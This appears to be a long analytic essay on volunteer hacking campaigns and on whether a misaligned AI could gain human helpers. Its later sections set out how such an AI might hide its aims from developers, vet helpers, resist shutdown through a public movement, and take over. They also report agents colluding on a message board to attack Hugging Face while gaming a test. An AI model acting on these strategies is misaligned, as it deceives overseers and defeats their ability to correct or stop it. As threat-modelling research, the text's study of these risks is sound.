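Online campaigns give volunteers more direction than Hassan Abujihaad had. Someone publishes a call for help, along with a steady supply of tasks that anyone with a computer can do. A small core chooses the targets and builds the tools, while a much larger group joins for an evening or a month and then leaves. The core tells these people what to do but doesn't know who most of them are, so they fall somewhere between a handler's agents and the isolated cells of leaderless resistance. Legal campaigns can also spread online, like the one to keep GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI was retiring.

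Two of the best-known illegal campaigns are Operation Payback, which hackers and their supporters ran in 2010 under the name Anonymous, and the IT Army of Ukraine, which began in 2022. Both relied mainly on denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website so ordinary visitors can't reach it.

### Operation Payback

Anonymous has no formal membership. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman describes it in *Anonymous* (MediaCommons) as a name that people use to coordinate disconnected actions, from pranks to political protests. Some of them turned to politics in the winter of 2008, protesting against the Church of Scientology. By September 2010 others had started Operation Payback against the American film industry's trade association. That December they used it against PayPal, Visa and Mastercard, which had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after WikiLeaks published secret American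 diplomatic messages.

The organisers presented the campaign as a protest. In Anonymous' *ANONOPS The Press Release*, they described themselves as average internet users rather than hackers and said they wanted to raise awareness, not damage the companies' critical systems. Volunteers needed no hacking skills, since they only had to lend their computers to the attack.

IT World Canada's *Online activists used 30,000-node botnet in PayPal attack* reports that a researcher at Panda Security counted more than 3,000 volunteered computers during the attack and knew of a botnet of 30,000 machines that also took part. A botnet is a network of computers that one person controls, usually without their owners' knowledge. If both figures are right, volunteers supplied about one machine in 11.

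The volunteers probably could not have closed the sites alone. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How pro-WikiLeaks hackers wage cyberwar without hijacking your computer* thought that even 10,000 computers would not seriously trouble Visa or Mastercard, so the campaign needed botnet owners to join. Dark Reading's *Botnet Operators Set To Join Operation Payback* reports that the organisers asked for such help and appear to have received it. According to Observatório da Imprensa's review *The Secret Lives of Dangerous Hackers*, the journalist Parmy Olson writes in her book about Anonymous that a single hacker closed PayPal with his botnet, though the review adds that others dispute this. How much each group contributed is unknown, but a few botnet owners probably did much more than the thousands of volunteers.

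The crowd still mattered for publicity. If one botnet owner had taken PayPal offline, newspapers would have reported a crime, but with thousands of people joining in, it looked like a protest. Coleman later listed the ability to attract media attention among the sources of Anonymous's power, in a paper whose abstract Schneier reposted in *On Anonymous*. Olson told RFE/RL that Anonymous often exaggerates its importance. She also thought attackers would probably frighten their victims more if they used the Anonymous name.

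### Arrests and an informant

The volunteers took a legal risk out of proportion to what they contributed. Many of them ran a program that did not hide their internet addresses, and PayPal gave the FBI about 1,000 addresses that had sent it unusually heavy traffic. In July 2011 the FBI arrested 14 people over the attack, and 13 of them pleaded guilty in December 2013. Most volunteers were never prosecuted, but those who ran the program were easier to trace than a botnet's owner, because a botnet sends its traffic from the computers of people who don't know they are involved.

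The FBI also got an informant in the core without planting an agent. In 2011 several Anonymous hackers formed a smaller group called LulzSec. That June the FBI identified one of its leading members, Hector Monsegur, known as Sabu, and he quickly agreed to cooperate. He kept talking to the other hackers for months while reporting to the FBI. His help contributed to the conviction of Jeremy Hammond, who was sentenced to ten years in 2013 for hacking Stratfor, a private intelligence company.

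The hackers had also become friends, which made them easier to identify. Coleman, quoted by Verso Books, says a number of them got caught for this reason. Two Irish members shared things on Facebook, and Hammond had mentioned that he had been to prison, which helped narrow down who he was. LulzSec's members had no handler to keep them apart, and they needed to trust each other to work together.

### The IT Army of Ukraine

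Unlike Operation Payback, which anonymous activists organised, the IT Army of Ukraine was called for by a government minister. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister of digital transformation, announced in Ukrainian and English, "We are creating an IT army". The Ukrainian version promised tasks for everyone. *The IT Army of Ukraine* (Soesanto, 2022) traces the idea to Yegor Aushev, a technology entrepreneur who had pitched it to Fedorov after the invasion began. The first task, posted on a public Telegram channel on the day of the announcement, was to attack 31 Russian banks, businesses and government websites.

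The channel peaked at 307,165 subscribers on 26 March. Journalists often gave this as the size of the IT Army, but subscribers didn't have to do anything. The official discussion group had only about 3,200 members, and Soesanto concludes that nobody, including the IT Army itself, knew how many people took part.

He found that the IT Army had an open crowd, which carried out denial-of-service attacks on the published targets, and a more skilled in-house team, which probably included people from Ukraine's defence and intelligence services. In May 2022 the in-house team attacked the Russian video site RuTube with the help of "two specialists". RuTube was offline for almost three days and seems to have recovered fully from its backups by 14 May. Members of the public chat did not discuss the in-house team's more complex operations, so someone following the chat would have seen only the simpler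 attacks.

Soesanto's evidence for the intelligence link is circumstantial. He argues that Ukraine's security services were unlikely to allow such operations in wartime without coordinating them, and notes that one of the channel's administrators avoided a question about his military background. Ukrainian officials say the government does not control the IT Army. Its press contact, a volunteer who calls himself Ted, says that any cooperation is unofficial and personal, according to The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks*. If Soesanto is right, the attack on RuTube is poor evidence of what volunteers can do, because professionals may have done most of the work.

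### How quickly the attacks faded

The early months of the war also gave researchers a chance to measure what a crowd of online volunteers does. Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, a study led from the University of Cambridge, wanted to know whether people on the fringes of cybercrime would become the committed volunteer army that many commentators expected. They covered the first six months of 2022 and combined several kinds of evidence:

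- 274,963 confirmed defacements, in which an attacker replaces part of a website with their own message, taken from archives where hackers report their successes
- 1.7 million denial-of-service attacks recorded by a network of decoy computers
- 441 announcements on the IT Army's channel, with almost 58,000 replies
- interviews with two hackers whose teams had defaced Russian or Ukrainian websites.

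On the day before the invasion, 0.6% of the world's recorded defacements hit Russian sites. On the day of the invasion, 14.5% did (209 attacks), but one person carried out 178 of them. Defacements returned to normal levels within about two weeks. Denial-of-service attacks on Russia began rising on 2 March and reached 1,137 victims on 6 March. They stayed high for about a month and then fell sharply.

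Interest in the IT Army's channel faded too. A post on 9 March with instructions for attacking Russia's payment system drew 240,000 views but only 421 replies, from 197 people. Similar posts between mid-May and late June drew about a quarter as much engagement. Some people may have taken part without replying, but views, forwards and emoji reactions also fell.

Subscriptions fell much more slowly than activity. By 10 June the channel had lost 16% of its subscribers, and by early 2023 it had about 200,000, roughly a third below the peak. Volunteers can stop helping without bothering to unsubscribe, so the number of subscribers understates how many have given up.

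Vu and colleagues also measured how unequally the defacers contributed.

| Defacements | Share by the most active person | Share by the ten most active |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, January to June 2022 | 8% | 30% |
| Ukrainian sites, after the invasion | 9% | 40% |
| Russian sites, after the invasion | 23% | 54% |

The number of attacks is a poor measure of how many people support a cause, because one person can carry out many of them. On 25 May the archives recorded 771 defacements of Russian sites, but a single hacker claimed 764 of them after breaking into a server that hosted 760 websites.

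Many of the attackers did not care much about the war. Of the 5,899 defacements of Russian and Ukrainian sites over the six months, about 5% carried a message supporting Ukraine and 2% one supporting Russia. Almost half seemed to be for amusement or reputation. One of the hackers whom Vu and colleagues interviewed described his involvement as "I join fast and leave fast". One interviewee also became afraid of arrest after the attacks received wide publicity.

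The defacers mostly ignored the IT Army's instructions, which makes them more like inspired attackers than an army following orders. They hit only 59 of the 3,845 targets it promoted, and none on the day it promoted them. Denial-of-service attackers followed the target list more closely, and 31% of the internet addresses on it appeared among the recorded victims at some point. But attacks made on the day a target was announced were only a tiny share of those on Russia.

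The results don't cover everyone who volunteered. Vu and colleagues left out leaks, malware and state operations, and their decoys record only one type of denial-of-service attack. The attackers they interviewed came from one Kurdish team and one Brazilian team. Ukrainians whose own cities were being bombed had a stronger reason to continue than teenagers abroad who wanted to impress other hackers.

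### Keeping the campaign going

The IT Army survived the loss of interest. Ted said that when he joined, "nobody really knew why it was created or how it was supposed to operate". By 2024 it had a team that chose targets and planned attacks, a group of software developers and a communications team. Each had someone in charge, but the IT Army had no overall leader.

The developers also made it easier for volunteers to keep helping. Kyiv Post reports that the software started automatically, updated itself and ran in the background, and that a later version let people set a schedule. A volunteer therefore only had to decide once to help. This reduces the effect of boredom, but such a volunteer contributes a computer and an internet connection, not judgement or skill.

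The Russian cybersecurity company F6 said in 2025 that the IT Army had "maintained its momentum", according to The Record. F6 said the group was increasingly attacking regional telecommunications companies, particularly near the Ukrainian border, because many had weak defences. It called the IT Army the most active group attacking Russian networks and said denial-of-service attacks had risen by at least 50% in 2024. A security company has a commercial interest in describing threats as serious, but the IT Army was clearly still operating three years after the invasion.

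It was also still looking for volunteers in March 2025, when it appealed to Ukrainians abroad, according to Vilni Media's *Ukraine’s cyber army issues a digital call to arms for the diaspora* (2025). The core may have needed them to replace those who had left.

CSIS's *The IT Army of Ukraine* notes that reports of the IT Army's attacks have become less common since 2022, as other Ukrainian hackers have formed their own groups. One of these, the Cyber Corps, appeared on Telegram in July 2024 and claimed that Ukrainian military intelligence officers had created it. Soesanto's *The Cyber Corps* (2026) describes the group as a small band of hacktivists and treats an internal split in the IT Army as one clue to the group's links with military intelligence.

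### What the attacks cost Russia

Serhii Prokopenko, an official at Ukraine's National Cyber Security Coordination Center, told The Record that volunteer hackers had forced Russia to defend itself with resources it would otherwise have used to attack Ukraine. He had a motive to praise them, but his argument is plausible. A bank has to defend itself against a crowd of hackers even if most of them are incompetent or soon lose interest.

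Some attacks also disrupted daily life. In April 2022 one member of the IT Army's chat repeatedly suggested attacking the state system that Russian companies use to register alcohol shipments. The organisers made it a priority target in early May, and the Russian newspaper *Vedomosti* reported that a large failure in the system had stopped producers and distributors from shipping their products. CEPA, an American think tank, describes an attack that knocked offline the largest telecommunications companies in Russian-occupied Ukraine. The companies blamed Ukrainian hacker groups. The IT Army claimed responsibility for an attack on Lovit, a Russian internet provider. CyberMaterial says the attack disrupted internet access, intercoms and payment terminals in Moscow and St Petersburg for three days. Russia's internet regulator confirmed the attack, but not who was responsible.

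Disruption like this rarely lasts. Ted accepted that the IT Army would not win the war, but hoped its attacks would wear down Russian businesses and the public. Volunteers on the other side have similar limits. In a report on 5,418 cyber incidents in 2025, CTAC found that hacktivists attacking countries that support Ukraine mainly gained visibility and had a psychological impact, rather than causing lasting damage.

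A campaign can also benefit the people who take part. Ted said the work was, for most members, "compensation for the guilt of not being on the front lines". Vu and colleagues, who are sceptical of the attacks' military value, compare them to the graffiti and protest of the punk movement, which did influence culture. The IT Army's organisers could reasonably value its effect on Ukrainian morale even if it barely hindered the Russian army.

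### Opponents in the crowd

Opponents can join a campaign that is open to anyone. The Record reports that some of the IT Army's subscribers were Russians trying to find out what it would attack next. The organisers could hardly keep a target secret, because they were asking hundreds of thousands of strangers to attack it. Soesanto found that some Russian hacking groups approved each new subscriber to keep out supporters of Ukraine, but checking everyone makes it harder to build a large crowd.

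The IT Army was much more careful about who joined its planning. In March 2022 the Belarusian Cyber Partisans, opponents of the Belarusian government who had attacked the country's railway computers that January, offered it intelligence, tools and help with operations. By the end of April they had received no reply. Soesanto suggests that the IT Army did not know who the Partisans were, whether it could trust them or what it could do if they ignored its wishes. The CIA had the same difficulty with Adolf Tolkachev. A skilled partner has to learn things that could badly damage the campaign if he is working for the other side, while a stranger who runs a program at home can do it little harm.

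Supporters also had trouble telling who spoke for the campaign. A Twitter account with about 45,600 followers used the IT Army's name but was not part of the group, and people in Anonymous cited the account when they claimed to be working with the Ukrainians.

Organisers can't force volunteers to stay loyal either. One hacker told Vu and colleagues that some of his friends had tried to help the IT Army, then switched to the Russian side because they felt badly treated. He also complained that volunteers did most of the work and got no credit. His account of the defections is second-hand, but these volunteers had no salary or contract to lose by leaving.

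### Work that a crowd cannot do

Denial-of-service attacks suit a crowd because small contributions add up. A thousand people who each lend a computer can produce roughly a thousand times as much traffic as one. Breaking into a well-protected system is different, because a thousand beginners may be no more likely to succeed than the best of them alone, and are much more likely to alert the defenders.

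Ted said that more destructive attacks would require the IT Army to overhaul its operations, which would be hard with thousands of volunteers scattered across Ukraine and abroad. He preferred to improve what it already did. Ukraine has separately considered a cyber reserve of professionals that would include the best volunteer hackers. Such a reserve would let a state use the crowd to find a few capable people, whom it could then vet and direct.

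A large crowd also can't replace someone inside the target. In early 2025 two new pro-Russian groups, TwoNet and the IT Army of Russia, began attacking Ukraine and its allies. According to Odessa Journal's *New Russian hacker groups target Ukraine and its allies*, the groups used Telegram to coordinate attacks and to look for employees of Ukrainian organisations who would help from inside.

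## The argument that a misaligned AI would not need to recruit

If some people bring secrets to foreign governments unasked, others might bring help to a misaligned AI, which would then have no need to look for human helpers. This argument has five premises:

1. Many of the most damaging spies volunteered.
2. Some people have comparable reasons to help an AI.
3. These people and the AI could find each other.
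4. The AI could distinguish genuine helpers from planted, deluded and useless ones.
5. The helpers would have what the AI lacks, such as legal identities, money or access to buildings.

The claim about spies is true, although volunteers seem about as common among the worst spies as among all spies. At least a few people would plausibly help an AI out of sympathy, conviction or greed, and some of them could be useful. The argument is weaker on whether the AI and its helpers could find each other, whether the AI could trust them, and whether it could then do without recruitment.

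### Finding an AI that hides its aims

A walk-in has to know whom to approach and what they want. Aldrich Ames knew that the Soviet embassy represented his country's main opponent and would want the names of American agents. Someone who wanted to help a misaligned AI would have to know that the AI existed and what it was trying to do. But if its developer also knew this, the developer could restrict the AI or shut it down, so the AI would have good reason to appear harmless to everyone.

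Chatbots seem to make contact easy, since anyone can open one and offer to help it escape without walking past a watched entrance. But a well-behaved AI would turn down such offers, and a misaligned AI that wanted to stay hidden would have to respond in much the same way, so the would-be helper couldn't tell them apart. The Soviet officers who ignored Mun's letters could later arrange to meet him in private, but a developer can usually read its chatbot's conversations.

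The AI could drop hints instead. But if a hint was vague enough for the developer to miss, people could find similar hints in a harmless chatbot's replies. The AI could also pose as a human activist or employer, much as Chinese military intelligence reportedly does on online job platforms. It would then be approaching people itself, and those who responded wouldn't know whom they were helping.

Most volunteers would therefore be unwitting, because they would believe the system was benign. They might campaign against its retirement or argue that it deserves legal rights, which could help a misaligned AI by making it harder to switch off. But the AI couldn't ask for much more without revealing that it was misaligned. Someone who opposes deleting a chatbot because it seems kind might be alarmed if it asked them to steal a password.

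An AI could invite help openly once a shutdown was no longer a threat. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky imagines AIs with a headquarters strong enough that humans would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. People who wanted AI to replace humanity would then know where to offer their help. But the AIs would have needed human allies before then, to get secure servers and property.

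### Sorting the people who offer

An AI that answered offers of help would have some advantages over a human intelligence officer. It could question many people at once, for as long as each was willing to talk, and compare what they said about their work with what it knew about their employers. It could also give them small, harmless tasks before asking for anything serious.

Long conversations help only if they produce evidence that an impostor couldn't supply. The CIA could compare Adolf Tolkachev's reports with other intelligence, but a chatbot may have little evidence beyond what the person types. If it can search the internet, it can check more, but a developer that controls its connection could also control what it finds.

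A developer could run a sting on its AI with much less effort than the FBI put into its operation against Jonathan Toebbe. It could invent a sympathetic technician in a few minutes, try the story on thousands of copies of the AI, and change the details until one of them accepted his help. The AI could ask the technician to prove himself by breaking a serious rule, a test similar to the one that finally exposed Aleksandr Zhomov. But the developer could stage the offence, and the AI might have no independent way to find out.

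Fantasists would be a problem even if nobody set a trap, because when few offers are genuine, most of the people who pass even a good test can be useless as helpers. An AI might also make its own vetting worse. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, points out that an AI can earn high ratings in training by flattering people. An AI that had learned to do this might encourage a user's fantasy that he ran a data centre instead of questioning him.

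The AI also has much more to lose than an intelligence service does. A service that trusts the wrong volunteer may lose an officer or an operation, but one report to the developer could end the AI's whole plan. Suppose it reveals its aims to *n* people and each of them independently has a probability *q* of reporting it. Then

chance that nobody reports it = (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 5%, the AI has a 36% chance of staying hidden after telling 20 people and an 8% chance after telling 50. To have a 90% chance after telling 20, it would need helpers of whom only about one in 190 would report it. The 5% is invented, but even John Walker's former wife, who knew him well, reported him after years of silence.

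A company could dismiss a helper's report as another user's delusion, but it could also read the conversation. The AI could reduce the danger by telling its helpers less, which would make them unwitting again.

### What remains after someone volunteers

Even if the AI could trust its volunteers, it would avoid only the work of finding and persuading them. It would still have to give them instructions, encouragement and a safe way to communicate, perhaps for years. Robert Hanssen still needed someone to collect his packages, and many of the people who joined cyberattacks on Russia in 2022 soon lost interest.

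An AI might be good at some of this work, since it could answer at any hour and remember everything a helper had told it. But its developer could interrupt the relationship at any time by retraining the model or withdrawing it, probably without knowing the relationship existed.

An AI that relied on volunteers also could not choose who came forward. If it needed a technician at a particular data centre, it could wait a long time for one to offer help, whereas a recruiter could look for one.

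So the five premises support only the weaker conclusion that an AI might get its first few helpers without looking for them. Those helpers could then recruit others, as Walker recruited his friend and relatives. The AI's plan would still depend on recruitment, even if the AI never approached anyone itself.

### Whether people an AI has persuaded are volunteers

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a year and then offers to help it escape is a recruit, like the wartime recruiters' targets, if the AI deliberately led him towards the offer. He is better described as a volunteer if the AI was only being pleasant, as it is to everyone.

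Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If an AI openly convinced a user that it deserved freedom, he would still be a recruit, but he would know what he was doing. He might not if the AI had deceived him about its aims.

AI can be persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. People rated their agreement with a political position before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human. AI moved their views 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The debaters, who included four world champions, had researched the issues in advance and could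 win cash prizes.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised about 7p more per person than a neutral conversation did, and AI raised about 21p more. Donating an extra 21p is a much smaller sacrifice than risking prison, but the result shows that AI can influence what people do as well as what they say they believe.

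Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An AI that talked someone into helping might therefore have to keep talking to that person, which is part of what a handler does.

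These experiments also put people in conversations designed to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to slow cultivation. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

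| | Shift in standard deviations | Equivalent shift in support for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably exaggerate the political danger. Open persuasion worked well, but it is also the method that a hidden AI's developer could most easily notice.

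But an AI needs only a few helpers, so the average may be the wrong measure. Suppose that sympathy for AI follows a bell curve and that only people at least three standard deviations above the average would offer to help. Among a million users, that would be about 1,350 people. If covert persuasion moved everyone by 0.034 standard deviations, the number would rise to about 1,510, and nearly nine in ten of them would have offered anyway. An openly persuasive conversation with every user would raise the number to about 4,150, though much of that increase would probably fade.

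The threshold is invented, and views on economic policy may be easier or harder to move than loyalty to a chatbot. The calculation also doesn't account for people who may respond far more strongly than average. But on these figures, a hidden AI would get most of its helpers from people who already sympathised with it, which slightly favours the view that it would rely on volunteers.

Researchers disagree on whether people resist AI persuasion once they know about it. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent made AI less persuasive, with the estimated effect in the same direction on all 60 British policy issues tested. The subject matter may explain the difference,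 since a conspiracy theory often depends on factual claims that an AI can refute.

### Finding allies or building a movement

Karnofsky thinks an AI could approach people itself instead of waiting for volunteers, because it would have plenty to offer them, including valuable inventions and instructions for making a lot of money. In one version of his scenario, humans try to keep advanced AI scarce, but a single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself. Its human allies then rent more servers, and to an outsider they seem to be running an investment business.

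This is a strong case that human help would be useful and that an AI could get it. Renting servers is legal and doesn't require a security clearance, so many people could do it, and some might not ask where the money came from. But Karnofsky treats human allies as one of several options. He notes that an AI might rent servers itself, by impersonating a customer or by signing a contract digitally and paying for it.

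The people with the most useful access may already be talking to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it. It wouldn't have to search for them or wait for them to volunteer. Reaching other people could be harder, since many online services require users to prove who they are.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an online essay, argues that trying to win over a small circle would be too dangerous for the AI it describes, which can run only in a large data centre and can't yet seize power by force. If the AI won over only some of the company's staff, the company might split, and alarmed outsiders could still shut the AI down. The AI therefore tries to make its shutdown unpopular with as many people as possible.

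The AI in this story attracts devoted followers with quasi-religious messages and a wider public with the promise of an economic partnership. It tells the powerful that they can't win and should join in. Each success makes the movement look more legitimate and attracts more support. One commenter suggests that people who already believe in AI personhood would probably be early targets.

Members of such a movement would not have to know the AI's aims, so the AI would not have to advertise a hidden cause. Supporters could openly demand that the AI keep running, and politicians might find it hard to oppose them. If enough people came to depend on the AI for their income, some would defend it out of self-interest, even without affection for it.

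But building the movement would require persuasion on a huge scale. The essay suggests that 25% to 30% of the public adopt fanatical beliefs with little resistance, but cites no study for this, and its author calls the whole scenario very uncertain. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult even with widespread AI, partly because most people will continue to follow little political news. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that the persuasive power AI has shown in experiments is having an effect outside them. The covert experiment with 3,160 people also counts against the essay, although its participants were not part of a movement in which they could influence one another.

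### Doing without people

A sufficiently capable AI might need neither volunteers nor recruits if people had already given it the access that a human helper could provide. Christiano describes a future in which AI systems write most computer code, run factories and data centres, make most financial trades, do most of the work of monitoring one another, and would fight any war. He thinks that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed.

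An incident in July 2026 shows how much AI agents can already do without human help. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

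The agents found working credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet, and they used an outside company's computing service as a base. They divided the work and passed on their notes before they stopped running. No human knowingly helped them. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed the idea as social engineering. A few agents got access to private datasets by requesting it, so whoever approved those requests may have helped unwittingly.

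One of the investigators, in the post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot". The attack is good evidence that AI agents can break into a company's systems without human accomplices, but weaker evidence that they could take power without them. The agents were running on computers OpenAI provided, and on 12 July many of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The agents lacked servers safe from human interference, which the human allies Karnofsky describes would supply.

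The agents were also trying to pass a test, not to seize power. METR did not examine whether they would have done more serious harm in other circumstances. It relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse the enormous record, and it warns that those analysing agents probably made mistakes it did not catch.

The agents' dealings with one another are also relevant to the original argument, because the group used recruitment as well as volunteers. Most of the agents that found the message board joined in readily, like volunteers, and this was enough for work that required little of them. But some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something. For these, a coordinating agent appointed "recruiters", which looked for agents that were close to finishing and sometimes put heavy pressure on them.

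After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent was trustworthy. Nor would it expose an investigator posing as a human sympathiser, who could sign every message correctly.

None of the agents alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. An AI could hardly expect 1,200 people to stay silent too. Nearly all the agents were copies of the same model, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases. An AI that can run many copies of itself may therefore prefer them to human helpers for any job that doesn't require a body or a legal identity.

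### Doubts about the takeover scenario

The argument matters much less if AI systems are unlikely to attempt a takeover. In his essay, Karnofsky assumes that AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another, then asks whether they could succeed. He doesn't try to show that they would make the attempt, so a sceptic can accept his answer and still think the assumption improbable.

Christiano does argue for the assumption, but he is uncertain about it. He says it is unclear whether penalising an AI for bad behaviour during training teaches it to behave well or to misbehave only when nobody will find out. He also considers it very plausible that further evidence will show his argument to be "just crazy talk".

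A takeover would also require many AI systems to have aims that conflict with human interests, those systems to cooperate, and people to fail to stop them. If these three conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all three would be one in eight. They probably aren't independent, since a flaw in a common training method could give many systems the same aims and make them more likely to cooperate. The combined probability could therefore be much higher, but a sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence of each condition.

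AI could be dangerous even without a takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts something they depend on, such as the food supply, even if no AI gains control of it. Such a disruption could do great harm even if the AI had no plan that a human volunteer could join.

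## Who might help a misaligned AI unasked

Some people want AI to replace humanity, some love a particular chatbot, and hundreds of thousands have reportedly signed up to do odd jobs for AI agents. A misaligned AI might find volunteers in any of these groups. But most people with debts and grievances never become spies, and sympathy for AI may be just as poor a predictor of who would break the law to help one.

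### The worthy successor

Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity as the dominant intelligence. One advocate is Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that they would want it to take their place. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes his argument that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is like a torch that carries its flame for now. Faggella thinks that if AI could carry the flame much further, and create kinds of experience and moral value that humans can't imagine, people should let it.

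On this view, the successor has to deserve its position. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, has a series about which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The full title of one episode, *Martin Rees*, sums up the British cosmologist's view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, makes a related argument for handing decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions, on the grounds that they would be more likely than humans to find the right answers and less likely to make horrendous moral errors. A misaligned AI that felt nothing, or that cared only about some trivial goal, would fail these conditions.

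The conditions rule out fewer misaligned AIs than one might expect. Vox reports that successionists think it wrong to align AI with human values, so a developer's objections to an AI's goals would not necessarily stop them from helping it. An AI could also claim to be conscious, and a sympathiser would have no reliable way to check.

Other successionists make less extreme demands. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense. He has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

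### Two symposia

In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the "posthuman transition" at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. According to Futurism's *Perchance to Dream*, he said the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion. He told *Wired* that the big AI companies know AI is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to talk about it.

He held another that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. To attend, Vox's reporter had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. The attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy.

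The guests wanted different things. Some were transhumanists, who hope to preserve a version of humanity by enhancing it. A biologist wanted to merge humans with AI and then let the AI control its own evolution, though he accepted that many people would not survive the transition. A researcher from one of the major AI companies said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

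That remark suggests that Faggella thinks his view is rare, while Vox says it is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Both could be right if few people hold the view but many of them build or fund AI. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who reports on San Francisco's AI industry, also found people who believe they are building a worthy successor, according to Qureshi's summary of a June 2026 interview. But we can't tell from a guest list how many AI researchers agree, since Carson was on it too.

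The guests Vox described were discussing the end of humanity over cocktails, which is much less serious than stealing a password for an AI. Successionists also have less need to act in secret than most spies did. Fritz Kolbe could hurt the Nazi government only by smuggling out its documents, but someone who wants AI to surpass humanity can take a well-paid job building it. Successionists might have more reason to act secretly if a government banned the work, or if a company were about to delete an AI that one of its employees considered a worthy successor.

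### Why successionism might spread

Jan Kulveit's online essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* tries to explain the appeal of seeing AI as humanity's rightful heir, without first asking whether that view is true. Most people who work on advanced AI know the basic argument that it could be catastrophic, but they are helping to build it anyway, and they want to think of themselves as good. Kulveit argues that this conflict is painful, so ideas that relieve it will tend to spread. Successionism relieves it by letting the people building AI see themselves as heroes.

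Grief at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread of a catastrophe and the wish not to end up on the losing side also push people toward accepting succession by AI. They can justify it with familiar ideas, by describing AIs as humanity's children, comparing a preference for humans to racism, or calling the outcome inevitable. Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people who work close to advanced AI, who also have the most useful access to it.

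An idea can be comforting and still be true, and comfort could equally explain why people believe that AI is harmless or will never amount to much. Kulveit accepts that his explanation therefore does not refute successionism. In an appendix, he gives other reasons for considering it false and dangerous. He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that nobody alive today has the right to decide on extinction for everyone who might come later. He also thinks successionists often defend the modest claim that some handover might one day be desirable, then act as if this justified whatever handover is likely to happen.

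His essay relies on quotations, not measurements, so it can't show how far the idea has spread or whether distress leads people to adopt it. If he is right that it does, though, successionism may produce fewer volunteers than its popularity suggests, because a researcher who adopts the belief to feel better about his job doesn't need to do anything beyond that job.

### What people think about AI minds

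*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The survey covered beliefs that might lead someone to sympathise with AI, but not whether AI should replace humanity. It defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel from one's own point of view.

| Median estimate | AI researchers | US public |
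|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that it will by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that it will by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that people could tell if an AI had it | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence needed before giving an AI some moral consideration | 65% | 67% |

The average estimates for 2024, 12% for researchers and 16% for the public, were much higher than the medians because a minority thought it fairly likely that AI could already feel. Any volunteers acting out of sympathy would probably come from that minority.

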